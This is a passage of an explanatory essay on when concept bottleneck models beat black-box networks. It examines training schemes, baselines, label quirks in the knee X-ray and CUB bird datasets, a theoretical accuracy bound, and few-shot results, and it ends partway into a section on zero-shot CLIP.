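# When concept supervision makes bottleneck models more accurate than black-box networks

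## Concept bottleneck models and the models they are compared with

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that works in two stages. The first stage predicts a list of concepts, which are properties that people have named, such as "bone spur present" or "black wings". The second stage predicts the answer from that list alone. The list is called a bottleneck because any input information that affects the answer must pass through it.

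Researchers build concept bottleneck models mainly so that people can read and correct the intermediate step. In several experiments, these models have made fewer errors than black-box networks, which go from input to answer through layers with no assigned meaning. The constraint is usually expected to reduce accuracy, because a black-box network can use any pattern in its training data, while a bottleneck model must predict the answer from a short list of human terms. Under what conditions does the bottleneck model do better, and is the improvement due to the constraint or to the extra labels that come with it?

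*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name. Its main example is a knee X-ray, which a radiologist uses to grade the severity of osteoarthritis, the wearing away of a joint. A black-box network would map the pixels x straight to a grade y. In the bottleneck version, a function g maps the X-ray to ten numbers, one for each finding that radiologists look for: how far the gap between the bones has narrowed on either side of the knee, how large the bone spurs are at four places, and how much the bone has hardened at the same four places. Another function, f, computes a grade from those ten numbers alone, so the prediction is ŷ = f(g(x)). If the radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can change that number and f will compute a new grade. Replacing a predicted concept in this way is called an intervention. The model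 needs concept labels only during training, and afterwards it predicts the concepts itself.

Almost any network can become a bottleneck model. Koh and colleagues resized one layer to have one unit per concept, then added a loss term that pulls each unit towards its concept's label. For the X-rays, g was ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and f was a small three-layer network. For their other test, on bird photographs, g was the larger Inception-v3 network and f was a single linear layer.

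### Training the two stages

Every training example has an input x, concept labels c and an answer y. The task loss, L_task, measures how far the predicted answer is from y. The concept loss, L_concept, measures how far the predicted concepts are from c, summed over all concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of minimising the two losses.

Independent training fits the two stages separately. It chooses g to minimise L_concept(g(x), c) and f to minimise L_task(f(c), y), so f learns from the true concepts. At test time, however, f receives g's predictions, which contain errors that were absent from its training data.

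Sequential training fits g in the same way and then fits f on g's output, minimising L_task(f(g(x)), y). This lets f adapt to g's mistakes, for instance by putting less weight on a finding that g predicts badly.

Joint training fits both stages at once. Over the training examples it minimises the sum of

L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_concept(g(x), c)

where the weight λ, a positive number, sets how much a wrong concept costs relative to a wrong answer. As λ shrinks to zero the concept labels drop out and an ordinary network remains. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. In between, g can bend the concepts a little wherever doing so lowers the task loss, and if λ is too small the units keep their concept names while their values stop tracking the concepts. Koh and colleagues picked the λ that gave the best task accuracy on validation data while concept accuracy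 stayed high. That was 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds, two numbers that are not on a common scale because the two tasks use different kinds of loss.

In the sequential and joint models for birds, the concepts are yes/no properties, but f takes g's raw, unrounded score for each one. Two photographs may both score as "black wings", one strongly and one weakly, and the difference can give f information about the species that the concept itself doesn't express. Information that reaches the answer without being part of the named concepts is called leakage. A bottleneck that leaks constrains the model less than it appears to.

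### The rival models

Whether a bottleneck model "wins" depends heavily on its opponent, and the literature uses several.

The standard model is the black-box network. Koh and colleagues trained theirs with the same architecture but without the concept loss. The X-ray version still has the ten-unit layer, but no unit is trained to represent a concept such as bone spurs. Because few black-box networks in practice have so narrow a layer, they also trained a version without it. The two performed about equally well, so the narrow layer was not limiting their standard model's performance.

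A multitask model also trains on the concept labels, but it predicts the concepts c and the answer y separately from a shared internal representation. Overwriting a predicted concept therefore leaves the answer unchanged. The multitask model is the most informative control because it trains on the same labels as the bottleneck model without having to predict the answer from the concepts. If both beat the standard model by the same margin, the concept labels probably caused the improvement.

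Models with a bypass fall between the multitask and bottleneck designs. The bypass carries information from the input to the answer without passing through the concepts. Opsahl and Antun (2024) built several such models in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*. One adds the bypass signal to the signal from the concept layer, another concatenates the two before the output layer, and a third predicts the concepts one after another at successive depths of the network. They designed these models for accuracy and gave up on interpretability as a goal. An expert can still correct a concept, and the answer may change, but the bypass may carry its own version of that concept and partly undo the correction.

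| Model | Trains on concept labels | Answer depends only on concepts | Correcting a concept changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | yes | yes | yes |
| Standard model | no | no | no |
| Multitask model | yes | no | no |
| Model with a bypass | yes | no | in part |
| Linear probe | no | no | no |

The linear probe, in the last row, has become the usual comparison in recent work. It is a linear classifier on top of a large pretrained network (the backbone) whose weights stay fixed. It takes little compute to train, and with a good backbone it is hard to beat. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) points out that some recent bottleneck models reduce to a linear probe with concept names attached, because both of their stages are linear. With backbone features h(x), a concept matrix W₁ and an answer matrix W₂, the prediction is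 W₂W₁h(x), and W₂W₁ is a single matrix W. The equivalence is exact only if W₁ preserves every dimension of the features, which takes at least as many concepts as there are feature dimensions. With fewer concepts, the bottleneck still constrains the model. The paper tested this by replacing the concepts with random letter strings or terms from Roman law. The linear bottleneck's accuracy stayed above 85% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When the concept stage included a non-linear step, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

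The same experiments show why a fair comparison needs the same backbone for every model. On that 100-class subset, a bottleneck model on Perception Encoder, a strong recent backbone, reached 96.14%, while a linear probe on the older ResNet reached 91.30%. The difference comes from the backbones, since a linear probe on Perception Encoder reached 96.56%, slightly more than the bottleneck. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses different baselines. It builds its concepts without human annotation and compares the result with a black-box teacher network and with a linear probe on the same dictionary of automatically discovered features.

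### Where the concept labels come from

Koh and colleagues ran their experiments on two datasets, and most later claims are based on one of them. The concept labels in both have peculiarities that affect what we can conclude when a bottleneck model is more accurate than a black-box network.

The knee X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study that followed people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each showing one knee at one of five visits over four years. No patient appears in both the training and the test data. The models predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe). The medical review *Osteoarthritis* describes grade 2 as definite bone spurs with minimal narrowing of the joint space, grade 3 as adding definite narrowing and some hardening of the bone, and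 grade 4 as massive spurs with severe narrowing and hardening. These findings are the concepts that a bottleneck model has to predict before the grade. Few tasks are as favourable to bottleneck models, because radiologists work out the grade from the same findings, so the concepts cover nearly everything in the X-ray that bears on it.

Radiologists recorded joint space narrowing for everyone, but they recorded the other findings only for patients who reached grade 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues, following earlier work on the same data, filled in zeros for the remaining patients, which affects eight of the ten concepts. A zero for a bone spur can therefore mean that a radiologist found none or that nobody checked, and in the unchecked cases the patient's grades determine the zero. As a result, the concepts cannot separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees,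 so Koh and colleagues merged the two, leaving a four-level scale from 0 to 3. The zeros probably also make the grade easier to predict from the concepts than full readings would. Koh and colleagues chose the ten concepts from eighteen, dropping eight rare ones, such as cysts, that were absent from at least 95% of the training data, partly because including them made the grade predictions worse.

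The readings also differ in quality. Two radiologists graded each X-ray, and a third settled certain disagreements. Two also read the joint space narrowing, while a single reader supplied the other concepts.

The bird photographs are from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, or CUB, and the model's task is to name the species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 images of 200 species from Flickr, about 60 for most species. They took 312 yes/no attributes, in 28 groups such as belly colour, from an online bird identification tool. For each image, one worker on the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, who was not a bird expert, marked the attributes. Workers differed on details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown.

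To clean up the concept labels, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label, including those where the wings are out of view. They then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. After the vote, all photographs of a species have the same set of concept labels, and no two species share a set, so the labels alone identify the species. Opsahl and Antun confirmed this by giving a logistic regression only the true concept labels, and it named the species correctly every time.

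Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, went back to the original per-image labels for the same 112 attributes. These agree with the voted labels on only about 82% of image-attribute pairs, and on only 84% of the pairs that workers marked as certain. The best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the per-image labels alone reached 37.5% accuracy on species. An image model could do better, since the per-image labels are noisy and the model may pick up differences of degree that a yes/no label misses. But 37.5% is far below 100%, which means that concept supervision on CUB, as most researchers practise it, is to a considerable degree a second form of species supervision.

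Caltech warns on the dataset's web page that CUB images overlap with ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may have trained on some of the test photographs. The bottleneck and standard models of Koh and colleagues share that pretraining, so the overlap should make both look more accurate than they are. That is a reason to trust the differences between their models more than the error rates themselves.

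### What "outperform" can mean

Papers say that a bottleneck model "outperforms" a black box in three situations, and the claims are not interchangeable.

One claim is that the bottleneck model has lower error than a black-box network trained on the same number of examples. This is the usual meaning of "more accurate", and it is most interesting when examples are scarce. The bottleneck model gets more information from those examples, however. On OAI, it gets ten extra numbers with every X-ray, many of which a radiologist had to supply. Koh and colleagues argue that this can still be worthwhile in medicine, where another patient may mean another invasive procedure, while a doctor already looking at an X-ray can note a few more findings with little effort. On CUB, the voted labels fit in a single small table of 200 species by 112 attributes, but producing it required annotating individual images.

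A bottleneck model can also have lower error than a standard model on shifted data, where a link between a cue and the answer no longer holds as it did in training. For example, photographs of one bird species may all have forest behind them in training and a coffee shop behind them in the test. On CUB, the bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues had higher error than the standard model on ordinary photographs but lower error once the backgrounds changed. This advantage depends on the concepts being less closely linked to the misleading cue than the answer is, and Koh and colleagues do not expect this to be true of an arbitrary list of concepts.

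The remaining claim is that bottleneck models have lower error with expert help. An expert corrects some of the predicted concepts, and f recomputes the answer. The standard model cannot take such corrections, so this compares a model helped by a person with a model on its own. That may be what a hospital wants to know, but it does not show that the bottleneck model extracts more from the image, and a fuller test would include the expert working alone. In the experiments of Koh and colleagues, the "expert" is a simulation that looks up the dataset's own concept labels. For the X-rays, that mostly means one radiologist's reading. For the birds, it means the voted labels, so correcting every concept comes close to telling the model the species, at least when every part of the bird is in view.

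## The case that a human-concept constraint always costs accuracy

There is a theoretical argument against all of these claims. A black-box network with enough capacity can represent any mapping from input to answer that a bottleneck model can, along with many others that ignore the concepts. So the best black-box model can never do worse than the best bottleneck model, and it should do better whenever the input contains useful information that the concepts leave out.

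### The proof and the size of the gap

Write R(h) for the expected error of a predictor h over all the inputs it could meet, and R* for the lowest expected error that any function of the input can reach. A bottleneck model predicts f(g(x)). Whatever f and g are, that prediction depends on x and nothing else, so f(g(x)) is itself a function of the input. R* is the minimum over all such functions, and therefore

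R(f(g(x))) ≥ R*

That is the whole proof. It holds for any list of concepts and any measure of error.

With squared error, which Koh and colleagues used for the X-ray grades, we can also work out how large the gap is. Let m(x) be the average grade among all X-rays that look exactly like x. For any predictor h,

E[(y − h(x))²] = E[(y − m(x))²] + E[(m(x) − h(x))²]

There is no cross term, because y − m(x) averages to zero at every x. The term E[(y − m(x))²] is the same whatever h we choose, so it equals R*. A bottleneck predictor has to give one answer to all X-rays with the same concept values, and its best choice is the average of m(x) over them. What remains is

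gap = E[Var(m(x) | g(x))]

which is the spread of m(x) among X-rays that share their concept values, averaged over all X-rays. Suppose two equally common knees have the same ten findings, but the pixels of one point to an average grade of 2 and the pixels of the other to an average grade of 3. The bottleneck model has to answer 2.5 for both, which adds 0.25 to the squared error that no model can avoid.

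The accuracy gap is zero if the concept set is complete, meaning that the rest of the input adds no information about the answer once the concepts are known. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) write this condition as y ⊥ x | c, meaning that the answer y is independent of the input x given the concepts c. They say that when the concepts don't encode everything the task requires, performance "necessarily degrades" compared with an unconstrained model.

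The claim that a human-concept constraint always lowers accuracy is a little too strong, even for ideal models. Suppose two bird photographs have the same concept values, and the pixels imply a 90% probability of a crow in one and 70% in the other. The concepts have lost information, but "crow" is the best guess for both, so the loss adds no classification errors. An incomplete concept set lowers accuracy only when the missing information would change the best guess.

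Leakage can also shrink the gap, without the concepts becoming any more complete.

### A worked example

Take 200 equally common bird species and a list of yes/no attributes, and suppose that 10 pairs of species have identical attributes. A predictor that knows every attribute of every bird perfectly can name the other 180 species without error. For the 20 species in the pairs it can only guess one member of each pair, and it is right half the time. Its accuracy is at most

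180/200 + (20/200) × 1/2 = 95%

More photographs don't raise this ceiling. A black-box network may still tell the paired species apart if they differ in something not on the list, such as body proportions.

When all species are equally common, the accuracy ceiling is the number of distinct attribute lists divided by the number of species, here 190/200. A short list of attributes can therefore limit accuracy severely. Seven yes/no attributes allow only 128 combinations, so they cap accuracy on 200 species at 64%, however well they are chosen. Eight allow 256, which is enough in principle to distinguish all 200 species.

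The shared pairs are hypothetical for CUB in its usual form, where no two species have the same voted labels.

### What trained models show

Koh and colleagues trace the view that concepts reduce accuracy to two systems from 2009, one by Kumar and colleagues for recognising faces and one by Lampert and colleagues for identifying animals. Both predicted attributes that people had named and worked out the answer from those. End-to-end neural networks, which learn every step from pixels to answer together, soon overtook them. This is weak evidence about the bottleneck, because the newer models both dropped the concepts and changed the learning method.

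Koh and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in 2020, with the same Inception-v3 network underneath every model. On the CUB test photographs, with nobody correcting the concepts, the errors were:

| Model | Species error | Average concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.175 | – |
| Standard model without the narrow layer | 0.173 | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.240 | 0.034 |
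| Sequential bottleneck | 0.243 | 0.034 |

The sequential model misidentified about 39% more birds than the standard model. Two standard deviations across training runs was at most 0.012, so chance does not explain the gap between the standard model and any of the bottleneck models.

With the voted labels, a g that predicted every concept perfectly would let f name every bird, so the table can't be measuring the gap in the proof. The trained g had an error of 0.034 over 112 concepts, or nearly four wrong concepts per photograph on average, although the mistakes probably cluster in photographs where the network has confused one species with another. Training g on concepts alone also gives every concept equal weight, including those that don't help separate two similar sparrows. The joint model, which is also trained to predict the species, recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy, possibly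 with some help from leakage.

So the CUB result shows a real cost, but the cost came from learning to predict the concepts.

In later work, the concept lists are often clearly insufficient. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, write that bottleneck models "often do not match the accuracy of an unrestricted neural network", and their own results support this. They started from a pretrained image network with fixed weights. For each concept, they took 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and fitted a linear classifier to find the direction in the network's features that separates the two sets. A sparse linear layer then predicted the answer from an image's position along each of these directions.

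On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this bottleneck reached 52.0% with 170 concepts, against 70.1% for a linear probe on the same CLIP-ResNet50 backbone. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes, it reached 77.7% against 88.8%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also took 527 concepts from a knowledge graph of everyday terms and located them in the features through CLIP's text encoder, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 60.0%. Adding a bypass from the features to the answer raised it to 69.1%, close to the probe. This pattern is expected if the concepts are incomplete. But 170 directions preserve only part of the backbone's features whatever their names are, so some of the shortfall may arise because there are few concepts rather than because they are human concepts.

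Their medical results are more mixed than their summary suggests. They say a bottleneck with only eight concepts matches the original model on two skin-lesion datasets. On one, the scores are close, with 0.947 for the bottleneck and 0.963 for the original model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the other, the bottleneck scored 0.736 and the original model scored 0.821.

These results date from 2023, and backbones have improved since. Tapli and colleagues measured the gap in 2026 on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and Places365, a large collection of scene photographs. The language model GPT-3 wrote the concept lists, and a vision-language model, which scores how well an image fits a piece of text, supplied the concept labels. The baseline in every row is a linear probe on the same backbone.

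| Benchmark | Backbone | Linear probe | Bottleneck model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | ResNet-50 | 47.33% | 33.64% | 13.7 |
| Places365, with distillation | ResNet-50 | 47.33% | 35.44% | 11.9 |
| ImageNet100 | ResNet-50 | 91.30% | 82.27% | 9.0 |
| ImageNet100, with distillation | ResNet-50 | 91.30% | 85.47% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet100, best labeller | DINOv2 | 92.72% | 92.22% | 0.5 |
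| ImageNet100, best labeller | Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 96.14% | 0.4 |

In the rows with distillation, the last layer of the bottleneck model also learned to imitate the probe's outputs. "Best labeller" means the most accurate result among the four vision-language models that Tapli and colleagues tried.

The bottleneck model was less accurate in every row, as the argument predicts, but the size of the gap varied. With the ResNet backbone on ImageNet100, the gap was 5.7 points when a model called SAIL supplied the concept labels and 1.2 points when SigLIP did. So a good part of the apparent loss from the concept constraint came from poor concept labels. With Perception Encoder the gap was small, but the bottleneck model still made about 12% more errors (3.86% against 3.44%).

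A linear probe is also a limited substitute for the best unconstrained predictor, since it cannot change the backbone or combine its features non-linearly. The gap could be wider against a fully trained network.

The strongest recent counter-evidence comes from concepts that no person chose. *AnyBottle* compared bottleneck models, with about 145 concepts each, with a two-layer network on the same frozen backbone. The bottleneck models were 0.4 points less accurate on average over six image datasets, but they beat the network on Flowers-102, a set of 102 kinds of flower. These datasets are small compared with full ImageNet. The result suggests that a narrow layer of concepts need not reduce accuracy much, but it doesn't show how a list written by a person would affect accuracy.

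### Signals that experts leave off the list

A concept list can be no better than the knowledge of the people who write it. *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example. Doctors correctly identify the cause of acute respiratory failure only about 70% of the time. Machine-learning models have done better and have kept their advantage across hospitals, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the models use features beyond those doctors rely on.

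One such model used a "saber sheath trachea", a windpipe with a distinctive narrowed shape, to recognise flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Wang and colleagues argue that most clinicians, if asked what a model should look for, would list over-inflated lungs but leave out the windpipe. A bottleneck built from their list would lose that signal.

The case is more persuasive about the gaps in particular lists of concepts than about the limits of human concepts in general. A model can also beat doctors by weighing familiar findings more consistently, so higher accuracy does not prove that it uses unfamiliar ones. The windpipe sign already had a name and a medical literature, so a more thorough list would have included it. Wang and colleagues argue that even when every risk factor is known, there may be too many to label. Their argument is therefore strongest where diagnosis is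 still poorly understood. It is weakest for knee grades, because radiologists define the grade by the findings on the list.

They also put the loss in a simple linear form. Let the answer be Y = aC + bU, where C is a known concept and U is an unknown one that can still be read from the image. Scale both variables to have mean 0 and variance 1, and call their correlation ρ. The best linear prediction from C alone is then (a + bρ)C, which leaves a squared error of b²(1 − ρ²). With a = b = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the model gives C a weight of 1.6 instead of 1, because C is partly standing in for U, and the remaining error is 0.64. More data would make the estimate of the weight more precise but would not remove this error. If a missing concept nearly always occurs together with a listed one, ρ is close to 1 and omitting it adds little error, at least until the two stop occurring together.

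Wang and colleagues then tested this on CUB, adding visual noise to the photographs in amounts linked to the species, as a misleading cue. On test photographs with the same link, the bottleneck model reached 71.6% accuracy and the standard model 75.7%. A bottleneck model with an extra path, which learned from the image whatever the concepts had failed to explain, reached 75.6%, recovering nearly all of the loss.

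### What the argument leaves open

The proof compares the best possible predictors. Nobody trains those. A real model learns from a limited number of examples, and its error above R* has two parts:

R(trained model) − R* = [R(best model of its kind) − R*] + [R(trained model) − R(best model of its kind)]

The approximation error is the difference between R* and the risk of the best model of a given kind. It depends on what that kind of model can express, and more data doesn't reduce it. The estimation error is the difference in risk between the trained model and the best of its kind. It arises because a finite sample represents the data distribution imperfectly, and it normally shrinks as the sample grows.

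The proof shows only that restricting a model to a list of concepts cannot reduce the approximation error. The estimation error can rise or fall. If the concept labels rule out many wrong models that would have fitted the training examples equally well, the bottleneck model may come closer to the best possible bottleneck model than the black box comes to the best possible black box.

An example with invented numbers shows the tradeoff between approximation error and estimation error. Suppose a concept list adds 2 points of approximation error, while a large standard model has none. With n training examples, suppose the estimation error is 6,000/n points for the standard model and 2,000/n for the bottleneck model. With 1,000 examples, the standard model is 6 points above R* and the bottleneck model is 4 points above it. At 2,000 examples, both are 3 points above R*. At 10,000, the standard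 model is better, at 0.6 points against 2.2. The theorem holds for both models at every sample size, but which one is better depends on the amount of data.

The bottleneck model does not necessarily have the smaller estimation error. The 2020 results on the CUB bird dataset suggest that its estimation error was larger there, since the bottleneck models were less accurate even though the voted concepts were complete. On the knee X-rays, however, the sequential and joint models of Koh and colleagues had slightly lower error than the standard model, even with the full training set. The standard model was therefore not the best unconstrained predictor, because no constrained model could have lower error than that predictor.

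The same distinction helps explain the 2026 gaps. When Tapli and colleagues added distillation on ImageNet100, the bottleneck model gained 3.2 points, although its concepts, its concept predictions and the form of its last layer were unchanged. The gain came from fitting the last layer better, so the concept list had not caused that part of the gap. The two-part split counts this further source of error under estimation.

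The proof also assumes that R is measured on the same distribution of inputs and answers in training and in use. On any one distribution, the best unconstrained predictor is at least as good as the best bottleneck model. But a predictor that is best on the training distribution can be poor on another, and the inequality does not show which of two such predictors will be better after the change. When Wang and colleagues removed the misleading noise from their test photographs, the standard model's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 55.8%, while the bottleneck model's hardly changed, at 72.8%. The bottleneck model went from four points behind the standard model to 17 points ahead.

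The proof also doesn't cover expert correction, because once a person supplies the true value of a concept, the prediction no longer depends on the image alone. The person may know something that the image doesn't show, and the best predictor with that extra knowledge can have lower error than R*. The inequality would hold again if an unconstrained network received the same corrections as an additional input, but that is a different network from the standard black box, and someone would have to train it to accept corrections.

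An unconstrained network can also learn from the concept labels used in training, as the multitask model does, and on CUB that model had the lowest error. So even where the theorem allows concept supervision to help, that is no reason to make the model predict the answer from the concepts.

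## The case for concepts when training data are scarce

Estimation error is largest when the training set is small, so that is when a bottleneck model is most likely to be more accurate than a black box. Before the 2020 design, Koh and colleagues note, researchers had used bottleneck models mainly for few-shot learning, which means learning a class from a handful of examples. A concept such as "black wings" occurs in many species, so a model can learn it from photographs of all of them and use it to recognize a species with very few photographs.

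Most experiments since then have found an advantage for concept bottleneck models at small sample sizes. The sample size at which the advantage ends varies between experiments, and in several of them part of the advantage comes from the design of the comparison.

### Knee X-rays

On the OAI X-rays, the bottleneck models had lower error than the standard model even with all 21,340 training images. The table gives the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true grades) on the merged 0-to-3 scale. The margin is two standard deviations across training runs.

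| Model | Error in grade | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | ±0.004 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | ±0.004 |
| Multitask model | 0.425 | ±0.010 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | ±0.024 |
| Standard model | 0.441 | ±0.006 |
| Standard model without the narrow layer | 0.443 | ±0.008 |

The sequential and joint models have about 5% less error than the standard model. The difference is modest, but the margins don't overlap, so it probably isn't due to chance in training. The independent model's lead of 0.006 is well within its own margin.

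Koh and colleagues then retrained the models on random subsets of the data. With about 25% of the dataset, or roughly 5,300 training X-rays, the sequential model performed about as well as the standard model trained on the full dataset.

To save computing time, they did not retune the models for the smaller subsets. They kept the settings that had worked best on the full data and used the smaller validation sets only to decide when to stop training. This weakens any comparison between two models at the same small size, because settings that suit 21,000 images may suit 2,000 badly, and may hurt one model more than the other. It doesn't undermine the 25% result, where the standard model had all the data and settings tuned for that amount, while the sequential model had a quarter of the data and the same full-data tuning. If anything, retuning would have helped the sequential model.

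The 25% refers to the number of X-rays, so it doesn't show that a hospital could recruit a quarter as many patients, which is often the expensive part. The training X-rays come from 2,456 people, nearly nine images each. If Koh and colleagues drew individual X-rays at random, a quarter of the images would still include at least one from about 92% of the patients (1 − 0.75^8.7). The result isn't a saving in labels either. A grade and ten concepts for each of 5,300 X-rays come to about 58,000 values, against 21,340 grades for the standard model, although many of those concept values are filled-in zeros.

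The task also favours the bottleneck because the concepts nearly determine the grade, and the filled-in zeros strengthen that link. Whether an X-ray gets zeros depends on both knees and every visit, so its concept labels can reflect how the other knee looked, or how the same knee looked three years later. The zeros also remove faint findings from exactly the patients who belong in the lowest grade. Some of the data efficiency may therefore come from grade information that entered through the concept labels. Repeating the experiment on only the patients with full readings would show how much.

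### Birds

The same experiment on CUB gave a much weaker result. Koh and colleagues retrained the models on training sets of different sizes, each with equal numbers of photographs per species. The independent and sequential models were less accurate than the standard model at every size. The joint model was slightly more accurate than the standard model, but only with little data. With the full training set of about 30 photographs per species, it was less accurate.

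Concepts help less here than one would expect. Every concept on the CUB list is present in at least ten species, so even three photographs per species give a model at least 30 positive examples of each concept. But identifying a species takes many of the 112 concepts at once, and the concepts are hard to learn. Opsahl and Antun trained several kinds of concept model on the full CUB dataset, and each model got 15 or more concepts wrong on about half of the test photographs. They used a frozen ResNet-18, a weaker starting point than the fine-tuned Inception-v3 of 2020, which averaged about four wrong concepts per photograph.

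The lack of retuning may have hurt the joint model. The weight λ on the concept loss also stayed at its full-data value of 0.01, and a small sample might call for more weight on the concepts. Opsahl and Antun, by contrast, searched for new settings at every subset size. In their small samples, the models with a bypass came out ahead.

### Short and long concept lists

The 2020 experiments needed people to label the concepts. Many later ones instead use CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and text to give an image and a phrase that describes it similar feature vectors. A researcher can then use the similarity between an image and any phrase as a concept score. The natural baseline is a linear probe on CLIP's image features.

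Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, used this approach to vary both the number of training images and the number of concepts. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, they asked GPT-4 for 20 concepts per class, such as "hooves" for deer and "jet engines" for airplanes. The prompt asked for concepts that a still image can show, but the list included "purring" and "croaking". They cut the 200 candidates to lists of 20, 30 and 50, fitted a linear regression from concept scores to classes, and compared it with the same regression on CLIP's raw features. The training sets ranged from 40 to 10,000 images, with ten random seeds for each size.

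The shorter concept lists did better when there were few training images, and the longer ones did better when there were many. The switch seems to happen between 100 and 200 images, or 10 to 20 per class. A short list leaves fewer weights to estimate, but a long one loses less information. The next section explains the formula behind this tradeoff. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also report that the bottleneck outperformed the raw features, particularly when images were scarce.

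That last claim is weaker than it looks because of how the concepts were chosen. Candidates were tested on a 50/50 split of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled training images, and the ones that gave the lowest error were kept. A bottleneck model fitted to 40 images therefore used concepts chosen with labels from far more images, while the linear probe got no such help. The choice of concept list has a large effect. In a separate test with the same CLIP model and the same kind of classifier, lists chosen this way beat those of an earlier method, the label-free concept bottleneck model, by at least 7.3 points at every training size and by up to 17.7.

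The other choice is the regression, which they solved exactly and, as far as they describe it, without a penalty on large weights. This version of CLIP gives each image 512 features. An unpenalised regression usually does worst when the number of examples is close to the number of features, so the probe should be at its weakest around 512 images, between the tested sizes of 320 and 640. A regression on 50 concepts does badly near 50 images and has recovered by 512. In the middle of the range, the bottleneck could therefore beat the probe for reasons unrelated to what the concepts mean.

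An appendix reports the same comparison on the bird photographs of CUB, the food photographs of Food-101 and a dataset of 47 kinds of texture, with balanced classes and five seeds. On all three, the bottleneck was more accurate with fewer than ten images per class, and with more images the probe began to overtake it. Ten images per class amounts to 2,000 images for the birds but only 470 for the textures.

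### Concepts from a language model

The most detailed few-shot results come from *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022). GPT-3 wrote 500 sentences about each class, a second language model split them into short phrases, and a string search removed the class names. A selection step then kept 50 phrases per class, favoring phrases that fit few classes and differ from one another. This step used only the training images available at each sample size, so it avoids the main problem with the CIFAR-10 study. CLIP supplied the concept scores, and a linear layer predicted the class.

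They compared this bottleneck with a linear probe on 11 datasets that include everyday objects, birds, aircraft, skin lesions and satellite images. Average accuracy was:

| Training images per class | Linear probe | Bottleneck model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.69% | 63.35% | +11.7 |
| 2 | 65.13% | 68.10% | +3.0 |
| 4 | 72.33% | 72.08% | −0.3 |
| 8 | 77.38% | 76.19% | −1.2 |
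| 16 | 81.53% | 79.11% | −2.4 |
| All | 87.38% | 85.72% | −1.7 |

The bottleneck's advantage ends between two and four images per class. Yang and colleagues report that the bottleneck is 1.5 points more accurate on average across the table, but without the first row it is about half a point less accurate.

On CUB alone, with a smaller version of CLIP, the bottleneck model was more accurate than the black-box model when trained on one photograph per species (35.1% against 28.4%). The two were about equally accurate with five photographs per species (55.7% against 55.4%), and the bottleneck model was less accurate with all the photographs (71.8% against 75.5%). An older model that scored images against descriptions written by people reached only 13.6%, 33.2% and 52.6% in the same three settings, so using human-written descriptions was not enough by itself to improve accuracy.

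The tuning is a small reason to discount these results. Yang and colleagues chose the learning rate and other settings on a development set and kept the model version with the best validation accuracy, so the one-image models depended on more labelled images than the table suggests. They also tuned the probe's penalty, which makes this comparison fairer than the one on CIFAR-10.

Why does the bottleneck win with one image? Write x for CLIP's vector for the image and t_c for its vector for phrase c. The score of class y is

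Σ_c w_yc (x · t_c) = x · (Σ_c w_yc t_c)

where the weights w_yc are positive and add up to 1 for each class. So the model always compares the image with a weighted average of phrases. Before training, the weights favour the phrases that GPT-3 wrote for that class, which means the model has a rough verbal description of every class before it gets a single image. A linear probe has to find its direction for each class from that one image.

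Their ablations, which changed one part of the method at a time, fit this explanation. When they picked the 50 phrases at random from GPT-3's output for each class, the bottleneck still reached 59.24% accuracy with one image, well above the probe. When they started from random weights, accuracy fell most at the smallest sample sizes.

Longer lists also did better at every sample size. With one training image per class, accuracy rose from 41.89% with one phrase per class to 63.03% with 50. In the CIFAR-10 study, by contrast, short lists did better when images were scarce, probably because each extra concept added a weight that the regression had to estimate from the images. Here, each extra phrase starts with a sensible weight. The advice to use few concepts when data are scarce probably applies only when the model has to learn from the data how much each concept matters.

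Calling this layer a bottleneck is also a stretch, because fifty phrases for each of 200 bird species make 10,000 concepts, more than ten times the number of features that CLIP gives an image. The constraint comes from the words and the rule that weights must be positive, and hardly at all from the layer's width.

### A stronger opponent than the linear probe

If the one-image advantage comes from text, a linear probe is the wrong baseline, because it doesn't use CLIP's text encoder. CLIP can classify images with no training images. It compares each image with one sentence per class, such as "This is a photo of a badger", and picks the closest.

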